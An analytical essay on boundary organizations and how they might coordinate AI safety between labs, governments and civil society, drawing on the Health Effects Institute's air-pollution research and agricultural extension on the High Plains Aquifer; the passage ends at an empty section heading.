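# Boundary organizations and the coordination of AI safety among labs, governments and civil society

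## What a boundary organization is, and what AI safety actors need coordinated

A boundary organization works between two groups with different aims and standards of evidence. People from both groups take part in its work, it answers to both, and it produces things both can use. The term comes from the study of science and politics. Guston, Clark and colleagues (2000), in *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, tested the concept on five organizations, including an institute that the US environmental regulator and the car industry jointly fund to study air pollution. Later authors have applied it to forestry, marine conservation and public health. AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, raises a similar difficulty because companies, governments and outside groups need one another's knowledge but have reasons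 not to trust one another with it. By late 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a joint standards authority.

### The actors, and why a shared goal is not enough

Labs are the companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They hold the models, the results of pre-release tests and the records of what went wrong, and they largely decide who else sees them. Governments can pass laws and compel disclosure but depend on others for much of the technical knowledge. Several have set up AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and research their risks. The American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce. Independent evaluators, which include companies and non-profits, have the skill to test a model but need the lab's permission to see it before release. Civil society,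 meaning campaigners, academics and professional bodies, can publish and protest but has no formal power over anyone.

Isaak Mengesha of the University of Amsterdam adds the cloud providers that supply computing power and the operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, that would have to cope with an attack or a failure. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) points out that none of these actors has authority across all the domains involved, yet a good response to a serious incident needs them to act together.

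Labs, governments and campaign groups all want to avoid an AI catastrophe, which would hurt every lab no matter which one caused it. But each lab can gain by letting the others pay for prevention. Suppose three labs can each spend $10 million on a safeguard, and each safeguard is worth $6 million to every one of the three, because an accident at any of them would bring lawsuits and strict new laws down on all. If all three pay, each spends $10 million, gains $18 million and ends up $8 million ahead. But whatever the other two do, a lab that doesn't pay saves $10 million and loses only $6 million in benefits, so it does better by holding back. If all three reason this way, none of them builds a safeguard. Economists call this free riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint or effort without contributing.

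Real labs do spend money on safety, so the example is too bleak, but Mengesha argues that they face pressure not to. Preparing for a failure benefits society broadly, but the costs fall on whoever slows development, narrows a product's use or keeps staff and equipment on standby, and the market rewards speed. Secrecy is also commercially useful, because a lab that keeps its intentions vague has more room to bargain with regulators and competitors. A published rule ("if a test shows this, we will do that") limits its managers' choices.

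The labs' published safety policies have some of both problems. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each defined levels of dangerous capability that trigger stricter safeguards. The triggers are internal to each company, and outsiders cannot easily see how a warning would lead to a decision. Anthropic's proposals, as Mengesha described them, also allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without them. This clause is understandable for a company that fears being undercut, but it makes one lab's caution depend on its beliefs about another, which rivals are badly placed to check.

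Uncertainty about the danger itself makes coordination even harder. Mengesha draws on experiments in which players pay into a common fund to avoid a catastrophe, much as countries might pay to avoid a climate tipping point. When players know how much money is needed, each can see that falling one share short would ruin everyone, so paying makes sense as long as the others pay. When they do not know, each share changes the odds only slightly, so players are tempted to free ride and contributions collapse, even among those who understand the stakes and would prefer that everyone paid. Similarly, nobody knows how capable an AI model must be to become intolerably dangerous, and labs and governments hold very different beliefs about it.

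Some of this is a problem of knowledge and some is a problem of incentives. The theory of boundary organizations originally focused on problems of knowledge.

### Boundary work and the things that cross a boundary

The theory of boundary organizations starts from the observation that the line between science and non-science is not fixed. In the 1980s the sociologist Thomas Gieryn studied how scientists distinguish their own community from frauds and pseudo-scientists, and called this activity boundary work. Guston (2001), in *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, summarizes the resulting view that no essential method separates the two, and that people draw the line according to circumstances and strategy. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, then studied scientists who advise regulatory agencies. Her work suggested that some blurring of science and politics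 can lead to more productive policy than the strict separation both sides profess.

In AI testing, how often a model produced working attack code in a trial looks like a technical question, and how much risk the public should bear looks like a political one. Deciding which trials to run and what score counts as a pass is partly technical and partly political. A lab that calls the pass mark "a matter for our engineers" is doing boundary work, as is a minister who calls it "a matter for Parliament".

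Blurring the boundary too much has its own dangers. Guston names two, the politicization of science and the "scientification" of politics, and in both he means that one side copies the other's habits without thinking. *Toward a general theory of boundary work* (Clark, Tomich and colleagues, 2010) describes them more practically. In politicization, officials look for research to support what they have already decided. In scientification, they avoid a public argument about who gets what by presenting it as a technical matter for experts they control. But if the boundary lets nothing through, researchers keep guessing what decision makers want to know, and decision makers never learn what research could offer them.

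Boundary objects help people work across a boundary without removing it. *Visual brokerage* quotes the original definition, which describes them as objects that "inhabit several intersecting social worlds" and meet the information needs of each. Guston's example is a patent. A scientist can use it to show that she made a discovery first or to earn money from it, while a politician counts it as a sign that public research money is producing something, and the two need not agree on what patents are for. Lahn's *Boundary Objects* treats the 1.5 °C and 2 °C climate targets in the same way, as a common framework that scientists and policymakers each put to their own uses. A shared test of AI models could serve as a boundary object if a lab used it to find faults before release and a government used the same scores to decide where to look more closely.

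A standardized package is stronger, because it is a shared tool or procedure that changes what people do on both sides. The US National Institutes of Health once negotiated each research agreement between its scientists and private firms separately, with a working group for every project. Over time, its technology transfer office wrote a model agreement that new projects could start from. Such a template can lead government scientists and companies to cooperate more often without either having to become more like the other.

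Both devices work only by consent, a weakness that Guston and colleagues acknowledge. A patent links science and politics only as long as researchers file patents and politicians accept them as a measure. The devices also don't settle how much blurring of the boundary is too much. Guston proposed putting an organization in charge of it.

### Three criteria, and two masters

For Guston, a boundary organization is one that meets three criteria:

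1. It gives people the opportunity, and sometimes the incentive, to create and use boundary objects and standardized packages.
2. It involves people from both sides of the boundary, as well as professionals who often act as mediators.
3. It exists at the frontier between the two social worlds and has a distinct line of accountability to each.

Most of the theory is in the third criterion, which draws on principal-agent theory, the study of delegation in economics and political science. A principal hands a task to an agent, and the agent knows or does things that the principal cannot see. Hidden information, or adverse selection, means the principal cannot tell a good agent from a bad one when choosing. Hidden behaviour, or moral hazard, means the principal cannot tell afterwards whether the agent did the work properly. The usual remedies are incentives and monitoring. A government that asks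 a lab to test its own model faces both problems. The lab may leave a known weakness out of its report, and it may run the tests under conditions that make the model look better than it is.

A boundary organization is an agent with two principals, and Guston argues that this makes it more stable. Each principal supplies something the organization needs, such as money, data, expertise or authority, and each wants a result that it could not get alone. Politicians want assurance that researchers are working on the goals the public pays for, while researchers want politicians to believe this and also want some room for their own questions. If the organization leans too far towards one principal, the other withdraws and the product loses what made it valuable, so the organization always has a reason to satisfy both. Guston compares the arrangement to James Madison's idea of balancing interests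 against each other, and describes the organization as safe on a slippery slope because it is "tethered to both" sides.

The argument holds only if the organization is roughly equally accountable to both principals. If one principal provides all the funding, or can leave without consequence, the second line of accountability is mostly nominal. Two examples from the workshop give reason to doubt that such a balance lasts. In Hawaii, a local branch of Sea Grant, the US programme for coastal research and education, had to stop teaching schoolteachers about climate change when the national office changed its education agenda. The Office of Technology Assessment, Guston's main example of stability through balance, served both parties in Congress until Congress abolished it in 1995.

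Clark Miller, a political scientist at the same workshop who had studied the climate convention's scientific advisory body, objected to the picture of two sides. He argued that it assumes science and politics are each fairly uniform, when the institutions on either side differ greatly from one another. He also thought the theory made boundary organizations look too weak, since some have real power over how others produce knowledge and make decisions. His first objection matters a good deal for AI, where industry is a handful of fiercely competing firms, government includes rival states, and civil society groups disagree with one another. A body that satisfies one lab and one ministry could still be unacceptable to nearly everyone else.

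Boundary organizations are different from boundary-spanning, an older idea in the sociology of organizations. A company spans its boundary when it sends people out to win resources or deal with threats, or brings a critic onto its board, in order to protect itself from outside authority. A boundary organization draws its stability from being answerable to outside authorities that oppose each other. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* notes that scholars developed the two concepts separately and consider them distinct, although that study found a use for both. An advisory council that a lab appoints, pays and can dismiss is boundary-spanning, even if its members are independent-minded. To become a boundary organization, it would need a second principal with the power to object.

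### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

Guston's criteria describe how a boundary organization is built, but not whether anyone will use what it produces. A research group at Harvard studied that question, and *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) explains the group's answer by starting with a simple situation and adding one person at a time.

When one scientist supplies information to one decision maker, the information needs salience, which is relevance to a choice that someone has to make. The two work under different rules, and the scientist may well answer a question that the decision maker never had. Farmers, for example, need to know when the rains will come as well as how much will fall, and a forecast that arrives after planting is no use to them. If a second scientist contradicts the first, the decision maker has to choose whom to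 believe. The information then also needs credibility, which means meeting standards of scientific plausibility and technical adequacy. When more decision makers with other interests are involved, legitimacy, the belief that the process was unbiased and fair, also matters, because they will want to know who chose the question, who took part and whose concerns the study ignored.

Salience, credibility and legitimacy are judgements by particular people, so one audience can find a report salient, credible and legitimate while another finds it none of these. For example, a minister will find a test of how well AI models can break into computer networks salient if it bears on a decision due this year. Security specialists will find it credible if they accept the method. The lab whose model came out worst will find it legitimate only if it believes that nobody chose the tasks to embarrass it. Most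 users cannot check the technical work themselves, and Cash and colleagues observe that they judge it by the process, the people involved and the record of the organization behind it.

Information has to meet a minimum standard on all three counts, and a surplus of one does not make up for a lack of another. The Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s failed on salience. It addressed questions that were of little interest to the parties to the biodiversity convention, and its intended audience largely ignored it. The early climate assessments were criticized instead for involving too few scientists from developing countries.

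This is hard in practice because improving one quality often damages another. Involving officials in choosing the questions raises salience, but it may lower credibility if outsiders suspect that politics influenced the results. Including a wider range of participants makes the process fairer, but it may shift the subject so far that the original audience loses interest. Sometimes the qualities improve together. Local people may know facts that visiting experts missed, so including them can make a study more accurate as well as fairer. Timing can also help. The US National Assessment of Climate Change first brought regional groups together to set the agenda, then gave the analysis to a narrower circle of experts.

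Cash and colleagues acknowledge that they "have yet to identify a successful formula for this balancing act." *From regional climate models to usable information* later restates the idea, saying that information is usable if it is salient, credible and legitimate enough. If the only sign that a report fell short of "enough" is that people ignored it, the framework can explain every failure afterwards but predict none. The framework is more useful as a checklist for designers, who can ask the intended users about each quality before the report comes out.

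*Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) groups a boundary organization's day-to-day tasks into communication, translation and mediation. Communication includes bringing the parties together early and often enough for them to influence the work. Translation means putting one group's findings into terms that another can act on. Mediation deals with open conflict over what to study, what counts as evidence and who gets a say.

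Clark and colleagues describe all of these in a research partnership called Alternatives to Slash and Burn, which began studying land use in 1994 at ten sites on the edges of tropical forests around the world. The natural scientists who dominated its early years tried to handle social and economic questions themselves and produced mediocre work. Joint field trips, which participants likened to retreats, did much to bring natural and social scientists together. For policymakers, the partnership summarized its results in a one-page table that compared the economic, social and environmental effects of different land uses without recommending any of them. A forestry official and a development official could each find the figures they cared about and see what the other stood to lose.

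### How good the evidence is

The theory is popular, but the evidence for it is rather thin. The December 1999 workshop that launched much of this research aimed to find out whether organizations of Guston's type existed and to learn from their experience. The organizers called it a "plausibility probe" and did not formally test whether such bodies improve the flow of knowledge. They chose their five cases as likely candidates. Charles Powers, who commented on the cases, had helped found one of the organizations discussed.

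William Clark, who closed the meeting, described himself as sceptical but very enthusiastic. He warned against looking at structure alone, since every speaker had treated how an organization went about its work as central to its successes and failures. The organizations that seemed to work had changed what researchers studied, but he left open whether they had changed what anyone decided.

Case studies from the next decade did not remove these doubts. Clark and colleagues complained in 2010 that most of the evidence came from single local or national projects, mainly simple ones in a few countries of Europe and North America. Their own study partly filled this gap by covering several developing countries, and it found six kinds of boundary work, more than earlier research had documented. But two of its seven authors worked at the World Agroforestry Centre, which was closely involved in the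 programme, and the programme also gave the study institutional support. Insiders know things that outsiders miss, but they are also inclined to see success. Latour and van Laerhoven (2025) were still warning that many general claims about boundary work rest on cases from the Global North and may not hold elsewhere.

Outside evaluation is scarce as well. *Building university-based boundary organisations that facilitate impacts on environmental policy and practice* (Cvitanovic, Löf and colleagues, 2018) found that research organizations seldom evaluate such initiatives and rarely publish the results when they do. The published literature therefore probably overrepresents successes.

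*Environmental science and policy* (Jensen-Ryan and German, 2019) is the broadest attempt to pool the evidence. Jensen-Ryan and German analysed 39 published case studies, checked their reading in 39 interviews with the researchers who wrote them, and looked for correlations between 47 features of the projects and whether policy made use of the science. They concluded that success may depend less on having a formal boundary organization and more on fostering the process through which science and policy mix, which is at odds with Guston's theory. This is also a weak test, because with more features than cases some correlations will turn up by chance, and the interviewees were not independent judges of their own case studies. Still, the conclusion fits Clark's warning in 1999 not to lose sight of process. The evidence favours early participation, repeated contact and attention to what users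 need, but it gives much less support to the belief that founding an organization will supply these things.

AI calls for added caution because the environmental bodies mostly had years or decades to earn trust, and an AI body may not. Mengesha argues that AI governance has to build its capacity to coordinate before the disasters that usually prompt such efforts, because learning by doing may be too slow or too dangerous.

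### Moving knowledge and sharing costs

Nearly all of this research is about getting usable knowledge from the people who have it to the people who need it. An organization that does this well may still be unable to make rivals accept burdens that each would rather leave to the others.

Clark and colleagues distinguish three uses of knowledge. Knowledge that only adds to understanding has to be credible. Knowledge that supports a decision by one person, such as a farmer or a minister, must also be salient. When knowledge supports a negotiation among parties who have conflicting aims and suspect each other of bending the facts, legitimacy becomes essential too. The forest partnership supported a negotiation of this kind, between conservation and development groups at odds over tropical forests, when it wrote part of the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, a United Nations study that involved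 over 1,300 experts. The partnership submitted its work to two governing boards, one for the research programme and one for the assessment, and the second had members from both camps. Major stakeholders on all sides accepted the result as a basis for later negotiations.

That result is impressive, but it stopped short of bargaining. Both camps had a common set of facts, and neither had conceded anything. Clark had gone further at the 1999 workshop, where he reported general agreement that good boundary organizations do not tell users what to do with the science. A body that sets a safety standard and expects labs to meet it does not fit that model. It looks more like a self-regulatory organization, an industry body that makes and enforces rules for its members, sometimes under a government agency's supervision.

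Knowledge can still make cost-sharing easier in at least two ways. If cooperation is difficult partly because nobody knows where the danger begins, a trusted estimate could move the labs from the second version of the fund experiment towards the first, in which cooperation has a chance. And if a lab would accept a restriction as long as its competitors did the same, an inspector they all trust could uncover hidden behaviour and tell the lab whether its competitors had complied.

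Neither remedy would help with the three labs and their $10 million safeguards. Those labs already knew every figure, and each held back because doing so left it $4 million better off. A more credible report would not have changed that. A penalty of more than $4 million would, as would the loss of a contract or licence worth that much, provided that someone had the power to impose it. Even the friendly forest partnership operated under the possibility of sanctions. It needed a government's permission to work in a country, and it could withdraw, along with its funding, if the government would not cooperate.

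Whether a particular body could coordinate AI safety therefore depends on more than the quality of its reports. Four questions bring out most of what matters:

1. Who pays? A body that lives on one side's money may find it hard to displease that side, whatever its charter promises.
2. To whom does it answer? Here the test is whether each principal can really do something, such as reject an appointment, withhold data or end the arrangement.
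3. What shared product does it make? It might be a test, a report, a model contract or a technical standard, and people on both sides have to want it for reasons of their own.
4. What happens to a party that ignores it? If the answer is "nothing", the body may still spread knowledge very well, but it will have to rely on goodwill to get anyone to pay.

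## The Health Effects Institute: a regulator and an industry fund one research body

The Health Effects Institute, founded in 1980, funds research on how air pollution affects health and reviews the results. Half of its core money has traditionally come from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which limits vehicle emissions, and half from vehicle and engine manufacturers. The institute was the first case at the 1999 workshop on boundary organizations. The usual account of its early years comes from an insider, Terry Keating, who presented the case there and worked for EPA.

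### Two sides that could not use each other's science

In the late 1970s, the EPA and the carmakers were fighting over emission standards and the studies behind them, especially the first ones on carbon monoxide. In *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, Greenbaum (2022), who was the institute's president when he wrote it, calls the research of that period "dueling, defensive science" that did not advance anyone's understanding.

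The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977 required EPA's Administrator to ban any new vehicle or part found to threaten public health, and required manufacturers to prove that their products posed no such threat. Guston and colleagues report that this put a heavy burden on the industry without making EPA any more willing to trust the industry's research. A carmaker could pay for years of health studies and then watch the regulator dismiss them as self-serving, while EPA would receive evidence from companies that had a strong incentive to leave out unfavorable results. Both sides needed research that EPA could believe, and neither could get it alone.

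Charles Powers and Michael Walsh proposed an independent institute that would give both EPA and the industry the best available science on vehicle pollution. Powers was vice president and chief environmental officer of the engine maker Cummins, and had earlier been a philosophy professor at Yale, according to Phillips, in *Ex-EPA Official Heads New Institute On Health Risks*. Walsh ran EPA's office for mobile sources, which covers vehicles. The two took their proposal to top leaders, including the heads of the major car companies. EPA's Administrator and the industry's chief executives discussed it in 1978 and 1979, and the institute opened in 1980.

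### How a study passes through the institute

The regulator and the industry each put in about $3 million a year, so neither could accuse the other of buying the results. The founding agreement had no provision for raising the sum, and the budget was still close to $6 million two decades later, after consumer prices had roughly doubled. Twenty-four manufacturers were sharing the industry's half when the GAO, the US government's audit office, reviewed the institute for Congress in *Air Quality Standards* (1986). They paid an average of $125,000 each, which is very little for a company facing a possible ban on its products. Persuading rivals to split a bill of that size is much easier than persuading them to slow down or redesign what they sell.

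The sponsors approve appointments to the board of directors, so each can keep out the other's partisans. This is the institute's first defence against adverse selection. The first chairman was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor, and the presidents of Stanford University and Bell Labs served with him. They had earned their reputations independently of both sponsors and could lose them over a rigged study.

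After that, the sponsors tell the institute what they need to know but no longer have a say in who does the science. The board appoints the scientific committees without consulting them. A research committee turns the sponsors' needs into projects, invites proposals from scientists everywhere and, with outside reviewers, recommends the best to the board. This guards against what Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, call "industrial selection", in which a company can fund honest scientists whose views happen to suit it and leave the others without money. Over time, the published research tilts in the company's favour without anyone having to cheat.

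Once the board approves a team, the institute signs a contract with it, whereas many funders give researchers a grant and wait for the results. The contract lets the institute define the work, require particular products and make separate groups collaborate. Staff and the research committee monitor the study and carry out regular quality audits. These checks address behaviour that a sponsor cannot see in a finished paper, such as losing records or changing the method without saying so.

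The draft report goes to a review committee that had no part in choosing the study, so the research committee does not judge the results of work it selected. The review committee commissions outside reviews, writes a critique of the study's quality and its implications for regulation, and publishes the critique with the report. Researchers may also publish in journals, but they must give the institute a full account of every analysis they ran, and the institute publishes both negative and positive results. These rules prevent sponsors from suppressing findings and researchers from reporting only the analyses that worked.

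The institute also takes no position on policy. Greenbaum explains that the board feared readers would see any later result as a defence of a position the institute had already taken.

### Good research that came too late

In 1993 the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the institute and found that its research was of high quality but lacked relevance and timeliness. In the terms Cash and colleagues later used, the institute had credibility but lacked salience. The safeguards were probably part of the reason, since a competition, a negotiated contract, audits and two rounds of review all take time.

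The Academy recommended a strategic plan, a more diverse research agenda, better relations with the sponsors, and leaders and staff who understood the institute's users. It also advised the institute to find sponsors outside the car industry and be less strict about "balanced" funding. The advice on balance fits poorly with Guston's argument for it.

The institute followed much of the advice. It brought people with links to other communities onto the board, looked at sources of pollution other than vehicles, expanded its sponsorship and began to reanalyse other people's data. It now writes a research plan every five years after consulting its sponsors and others. But in 2000 it still typically got half its money from EPA and half from industry, by then 28 companies. The most useful change was the reanalysis of existing data, which let the institute contribute when a dispute was already under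 way.

### The reanalysis of the Six Cities and Cancer Society studies

In 1997 EPA set its first national limit for fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across and come largely from burning fuel. It relied in part on the Harvard Six Cities Study of 1993 and a larger 1995 study that used data from the American Cancer Society. Both had followed large groups of adults for years and compared death rates in cleaner and dirtier cities.

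Critics argued that the researchers might not have adjusted properly for smoking or lack of exercise, and that a few years of air measurements could not represent decades of exposure. They also wanted the data, and some members of Congress and industry groups said that anything produced with federal money should be public. But the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality. Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* reports that opponents attacked the Six Cities work as "secret science".

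Industry, members of Congress and other scientists pressed EPA, which pressed Harvard and the Cancer Society to let others check the work. In April 1997 a Harvard dean wrote to Greenbaum asking whether the institute would do this, and the Cancer Society later made the same request. The arrangements matter as much as the results, and the Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) describes them in detail.

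The board appointed nine experts to oversee the project and excluded anyone who had worked on the original studies. It considered what candidates had said publicly about the proposed limit, and how they had said it, but did not automatically exclude those who had spoken. A separate advisory board, with members from industry, government, universities and campaign groups, commented on the plan early on. About 75 people, including the original researchers and their critics, attended a workshop on what the reanalysis should test. Thirteen teams applied. The experts assessed their skill first and then their conflicts of interest, such as close ties to Harvard or having helped write EPA's review of the science. They chose a Canadian group led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

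In March 1998 everyone involved signed a memorandum on access to the data, which the original researchers continued to own. Krewski's team could use the records in a secure computing facility, but had to protect the participants' identities and return or destroy its copies at the end. The original researchers answered technical questions and could publish comments on the outcome, but took no part in the analysis.

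The team first audited a sample of the records and tried to reproduce the published figures. The key figure in each study is a relative risk, the death rate in the most polluted city divided by the rate in the least polluted one, after adjusting for differences such as smoking. A relative risk of 1.26 means the death rate is 26% higher in the most polluted city.

| | Six Cities | American Cancer Society |
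|---|---|---|
| Adults followed | 8,111 | 552,138 |
| Period | 14 to 16 years from the mid-1970s | 1982 to 1989 |
| Cities with fine-particle data | 6 | 50 |
| Difference in fine particles, most to least polluted (micrograms per cubic metre) | 18.6 | 24.5 |
| Relative risk of death, original | 1.26 | 1.17 |
| Relative risk of death, reanalysis | 1.28 | 1.18 |

The audit found some mistakes in how the original researchers had coded or included participants, but correcting them did not materially change the results. The team could not audit the air measurements in the Cancer Society study, so it built a new set from historical records and got essentially the same answer.

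The team then tested whether other factors could explain the result. It added personal characteristics that the first analyses had left out, such as physical activity and marital status, and features of the cities, such as income, the number of hospital beds and the hardness of the water. Most of these changed the result little. The link between particles and deaths was stronger among people who had not finished high school. In the Six Cities study, the link became much weaker when the team allowed for the general fall in pollution over the study's years, though it remained statistically significant. Neighbouring cities also tended to have similar pollution and death rates, and correcting for this weakened the association in the Cancer Society data. So did including sulphur dioxide, another pollutant from burning fuel, which had its own association with mortality.

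The reanalysis confirmed that the original researchers had not made up, mishandled or miscalculated their results, and that the most obvious alternative explanations did not account for the deaths. It left open how much of the harm came from fine particles rather than the mixture they travel in, and whether risk rises in a straight line with exposure. The institute's reviewers added that no single study of this kind could establish that pollution causes deaths. The reanalysis also did not decide how strict the limit should be, which depends on how much a society will pay to prevent a death. Some people had wanted the data made public, but the memorandum had opened the records to only one trusted team.

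The final report also came more than three years after Harvard's letter, too late for the 1997 decision, so its results were aimed at EPA's next review. It is hard to say how much they changed EPA's actions, since the agency had already chosen a limit and the reanalysis supported its evidence. Their main effect was probably to remove a good argument for ignoring that evidence. Later work strengthened the evidence. DieselNet's *New HEI study confirms health risks from particle pollution* (2009) describes an extended analysis of the Cancer Society data in which the link between particle pollution and deaths from heart disease looked stronger than before. Researchers funded by the institute later found higher risks among 68.5 million older Americans even where pollution was below the US limits then in force, according to RNRF's *New U.S. Study Reports Health Effects at Air Pollution Levels*.

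### Four answers, and what an AI version would need

No one seems to have published a proposal for an AI version of the institute, but several proposals from 2025 and 2026 include parts of its design.

EPA and the manufacturers still fund the institute, but EPA's half has shrunk. EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) gives its contribution for 2015 to 2020 as $25 million, or about $5 million a year. In September 2025 EPA awarded $15 million for the next five years, or $3 million a year, according to HigherGov, a database of government contracts and grants. EPA gave the same yearly amount in the 1980s, but consumer prices have roughly quadrupled since the institute opened. EPA's contribution could have fallen further, because the president had proposed halving the agency's budget for 2026. Congress cut the budget by only 4%, as Healthy Schools Network's *EPA's School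 Environment Health Program Supported by Congress* reports. The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Annual Report 2025* lists 19 vehicle and engine makers alongside EPA as sponsors of its research programme. Foundations, oil companies and international bodies support other parts of its work.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a common fund that would choose and pay the people who test models, so that no lab hires its own assessor. The fund could grow out of the AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. Nearly all the money would still come from the industry, with some from philanthropy. A government would struggle to match the industry's contribution. Three labs would together put in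 $30 million to $150 million, while the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million.

In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, Wallsten (2026) doubts that any body dependent on the goodwill of those it studies can stay rigorous. He thinks such bodies drift towards consensus, and he would give a small research institute an irrevocable endowment that yields about $12 million a year. The Health Effects Institute is a partial counterexample, because it has relied on its sponsors' money for over 45 years and has published findings that support stricter limits. Unlike purely industry-funded bodies, though, it had a second sponsor with opposing interests.

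Both sponsors of the Health Effects Institute must agree to its board, and each can reconsider its support when the five-year plan comes up for renewal. This makes the institute somewhat accountable to each of them, provided that they want different things. In July 2026 EPA's Administrator proposed rolling back parts of the emission rules for heavy-duty vehicles (Merino, 2026, *Zeldin proposes rolling back Biden-era truck emissions rules*). If the regulator and the industry both come to prefer looser rules, neither will counterbalance the other, despite their equal funding, and the people who breathe the exhaust have no vote on board appointments. There is no sign yet that the institute has changed its work to suit its sponsors. Its 2025 report features a study which found that national tailpipe rules have probably reduced harm to newborns. But an AI body could face the same problem from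 the start if its government saw the labs mainly as national champions. It would help to give a third party, independent of both the government and the labs, the same power to block appointments.

The institute publishes a study with an independent critique attached, which carmakers and regulators can both cite. Its researchers can measure air pollution and count deaths without a carmaker's permission, but AI researchers depend more on the companies they study. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that technology companies control the data scientists need to judge their products, as if oil companies alone held the data on fossil fuels and the climate. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, note that labs grant access to their models at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. They propose putting funding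 and access in the same multiyear agreement, including access to models that a lab uses only internally, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. Wallsten's institute would avoid this problem by studying incentives and institutions, which requires no access to models, but it could not determine whether a particular model was dangerous.

The 1998 memorandum is a useful template because it let outsiders check sensitive records without taking ownership of them or making them public. But a three-year reanalysis would be too slow for AI. Under a proposal that Nguyen and colleagues discuss, labs would submit models for testing up to thirty days before release, so findings that took three years would be mostly of historical interest. An AI institute would need to agree on access, reviewers and methods before any dispute began.

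The institute cannot punish a party that ignores it, whether by fining a carmaker or overruling EPA. The pressure on carmakers came from the 1977 law, under which a manufacturer without believable evidence of safety risked losing the right to sell a vehicle. EPA had a weaker reason to pay attention, since defending a rule against evidence from an institute it had helped to create would have been awkward. An AI lab that does not have to prove its model safe has much less use for evidence a regulator would believe, and can treat a joint institute as public relations. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does call for independent assessments in some circumstances, and the American proposal would eventually make testing a condition of releasing a model in the United States. The legal burden to prove safety is the one condition behind the Health Effects Institute that the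 labs and their funders could not create by agreement among themselves.

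## Agricultural extension and the depletion of the High Plains Aquifer

The Health Effects Institute works for one regulator and a few dozen companies. Agricultural extension, the American public service that takes university research to farmers and farmers' problems to researchers, has far more people to satisfy and reaches them through county agents. One of its many subjects is the High Plains Aquifer, underground water that lies beneath parts of eight states and that farmers have been draining since about 1950. A farmer who pumps less leaves water that a neighbour can pump, so the aquifer is a good place to see how far trusted information goes towards getting people to share a burden.

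### Colleges, experiment stations and county agents

Congress created the system in three steps. The Morrill Act of 1862 gave each state federal land to sell, and the proceeds paid for the land-grant colleges, which taught agriculture and engineering. The new colleges had little organized research to teach from, so in 1887 Congress funded experiment stations and told them to consider each state's conditions and needs. The Smith-Lever Act of 1914 then set up the Cooperative Extension Service, a joint effort of the Department of Agriculture and the colleges, to teach people who were not enrolled.

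Most farmers know the system through the county agent, now often called a county educator. Guston and colleagues describe an agent who turns a college's general findings into advice for a particular place, runs demonstrations and field trials with farmers, and encourages researchers to study what those farmers need to know.

The agent answers to both an elected county committee and the college. The committee helps to set priorities and can recommend that the college hire or dismiss someone, but the college is the employer and makes the decision. An agent can therefore get into trouble for neglecting local farmers or for giving advice that the college's scientists would reject. This is close to the dual accountability in Guston's theory, though the college has more power over the agent than the committee does.

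Extension has not always kept farmers' loyalty. According to High Country News, many of the high-tech farms that survived the farm crisis relied less and less on the county agent and took advice from the companies that sold them fertilizer and pesticides. Small farmers, many of them interested in organic methods, thought extension was too close to the agrochemical industry and began sharing information among themselves. An elected committee probably does little to prevent this, since people who have given up on a service are unlikely to help run it.

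### The aquifer as a commons, and Cash's study

Irrigated land above the aquifer grew from 2.1 million acres in 1949 to 13.7 million in 1980, according to the US Geological Survey's *Water-Level and Recoverable Water in Storage Changes, High Plains Aquifer*. Rain refills much of the aquifer slowly, and people noticed falling water levels as early as the 1940s.

The aquifer is a commons, a resource that many people share and each depletes for the others. Pumping lowers the water under nearby farms, including those across a county or state line, though pumping in Nebraska does not lower the water in Texas. Lambert, Golden and colleagues (2025), in *The Impacts of a Local Enhanced Management Area on Groundwater Use*, give several reasons why farmers seldom cut back voluntarily. They note that using less water raises the risk of a poor harvest and may mean switching to a less valuable crop, and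 that somebody else may pump the water a farmer saves.

David Cash, one of the Harvard researchers behind the framework of salience, credibility and legitimacy, wanted to know whether extension helped people manage the aquifer's depletion. He began with about 50 interviews in Kansas, Nebraska and Texas, reported in *Assessing and Addressing Cross-Scale Environmental Risks* (Cash, 1998). By the 1999 workshop on boundary organizations, he had interviewed more than 80 scientists, water managers, extension agents and farmers. He had also surveyed 220 county agents and collected data on water and irrigation for nine counties in the three states. He hypothesized that water management would be more effective where the system for sharing information and making decisions had the features of a boundary organization.

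The survey found that county agents talked often with farmers, the nearest research stations and scientists at the state college, though not with everyone at every level. The interviews gave similar results. When states set up local water districts, extension already had trusted contacts and used them to connect the new districts with researchers. Cash (2000), in *In Order to Aid in Diffusing Useful and Practical Information*, concluded that boundary organizations had been instrumental in a system that "successfully addresses depletion" in some parts of the region. He later presented Nebraska, one of the three states, as an example to follow in *Innovative Natural Resource Management: Nebraska's Model for Linking Science and Decisionmaking* (Cash, 2003).

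This evidence is suggestive, and Cash himself called it a preliminary test. It covers only nine counties, which differ in rainfall, state law and the amount of water beneath them. Extension operates throughout the United States, so its presence alone cannot explain why one county managed its water better than another. The strength of its links might explain the difference, but the causation could also run the other way, because people who already take water seriously have more reason to call their county's agent. The abstract of the journal version, *In order to aid in diffusing useful and practical information*, makes a more cautious claim, crediting boundary organizations with helping to create and maintain a system "for addressing depletion" but leaving out the word "successfully".

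### A model that neither side could build alone

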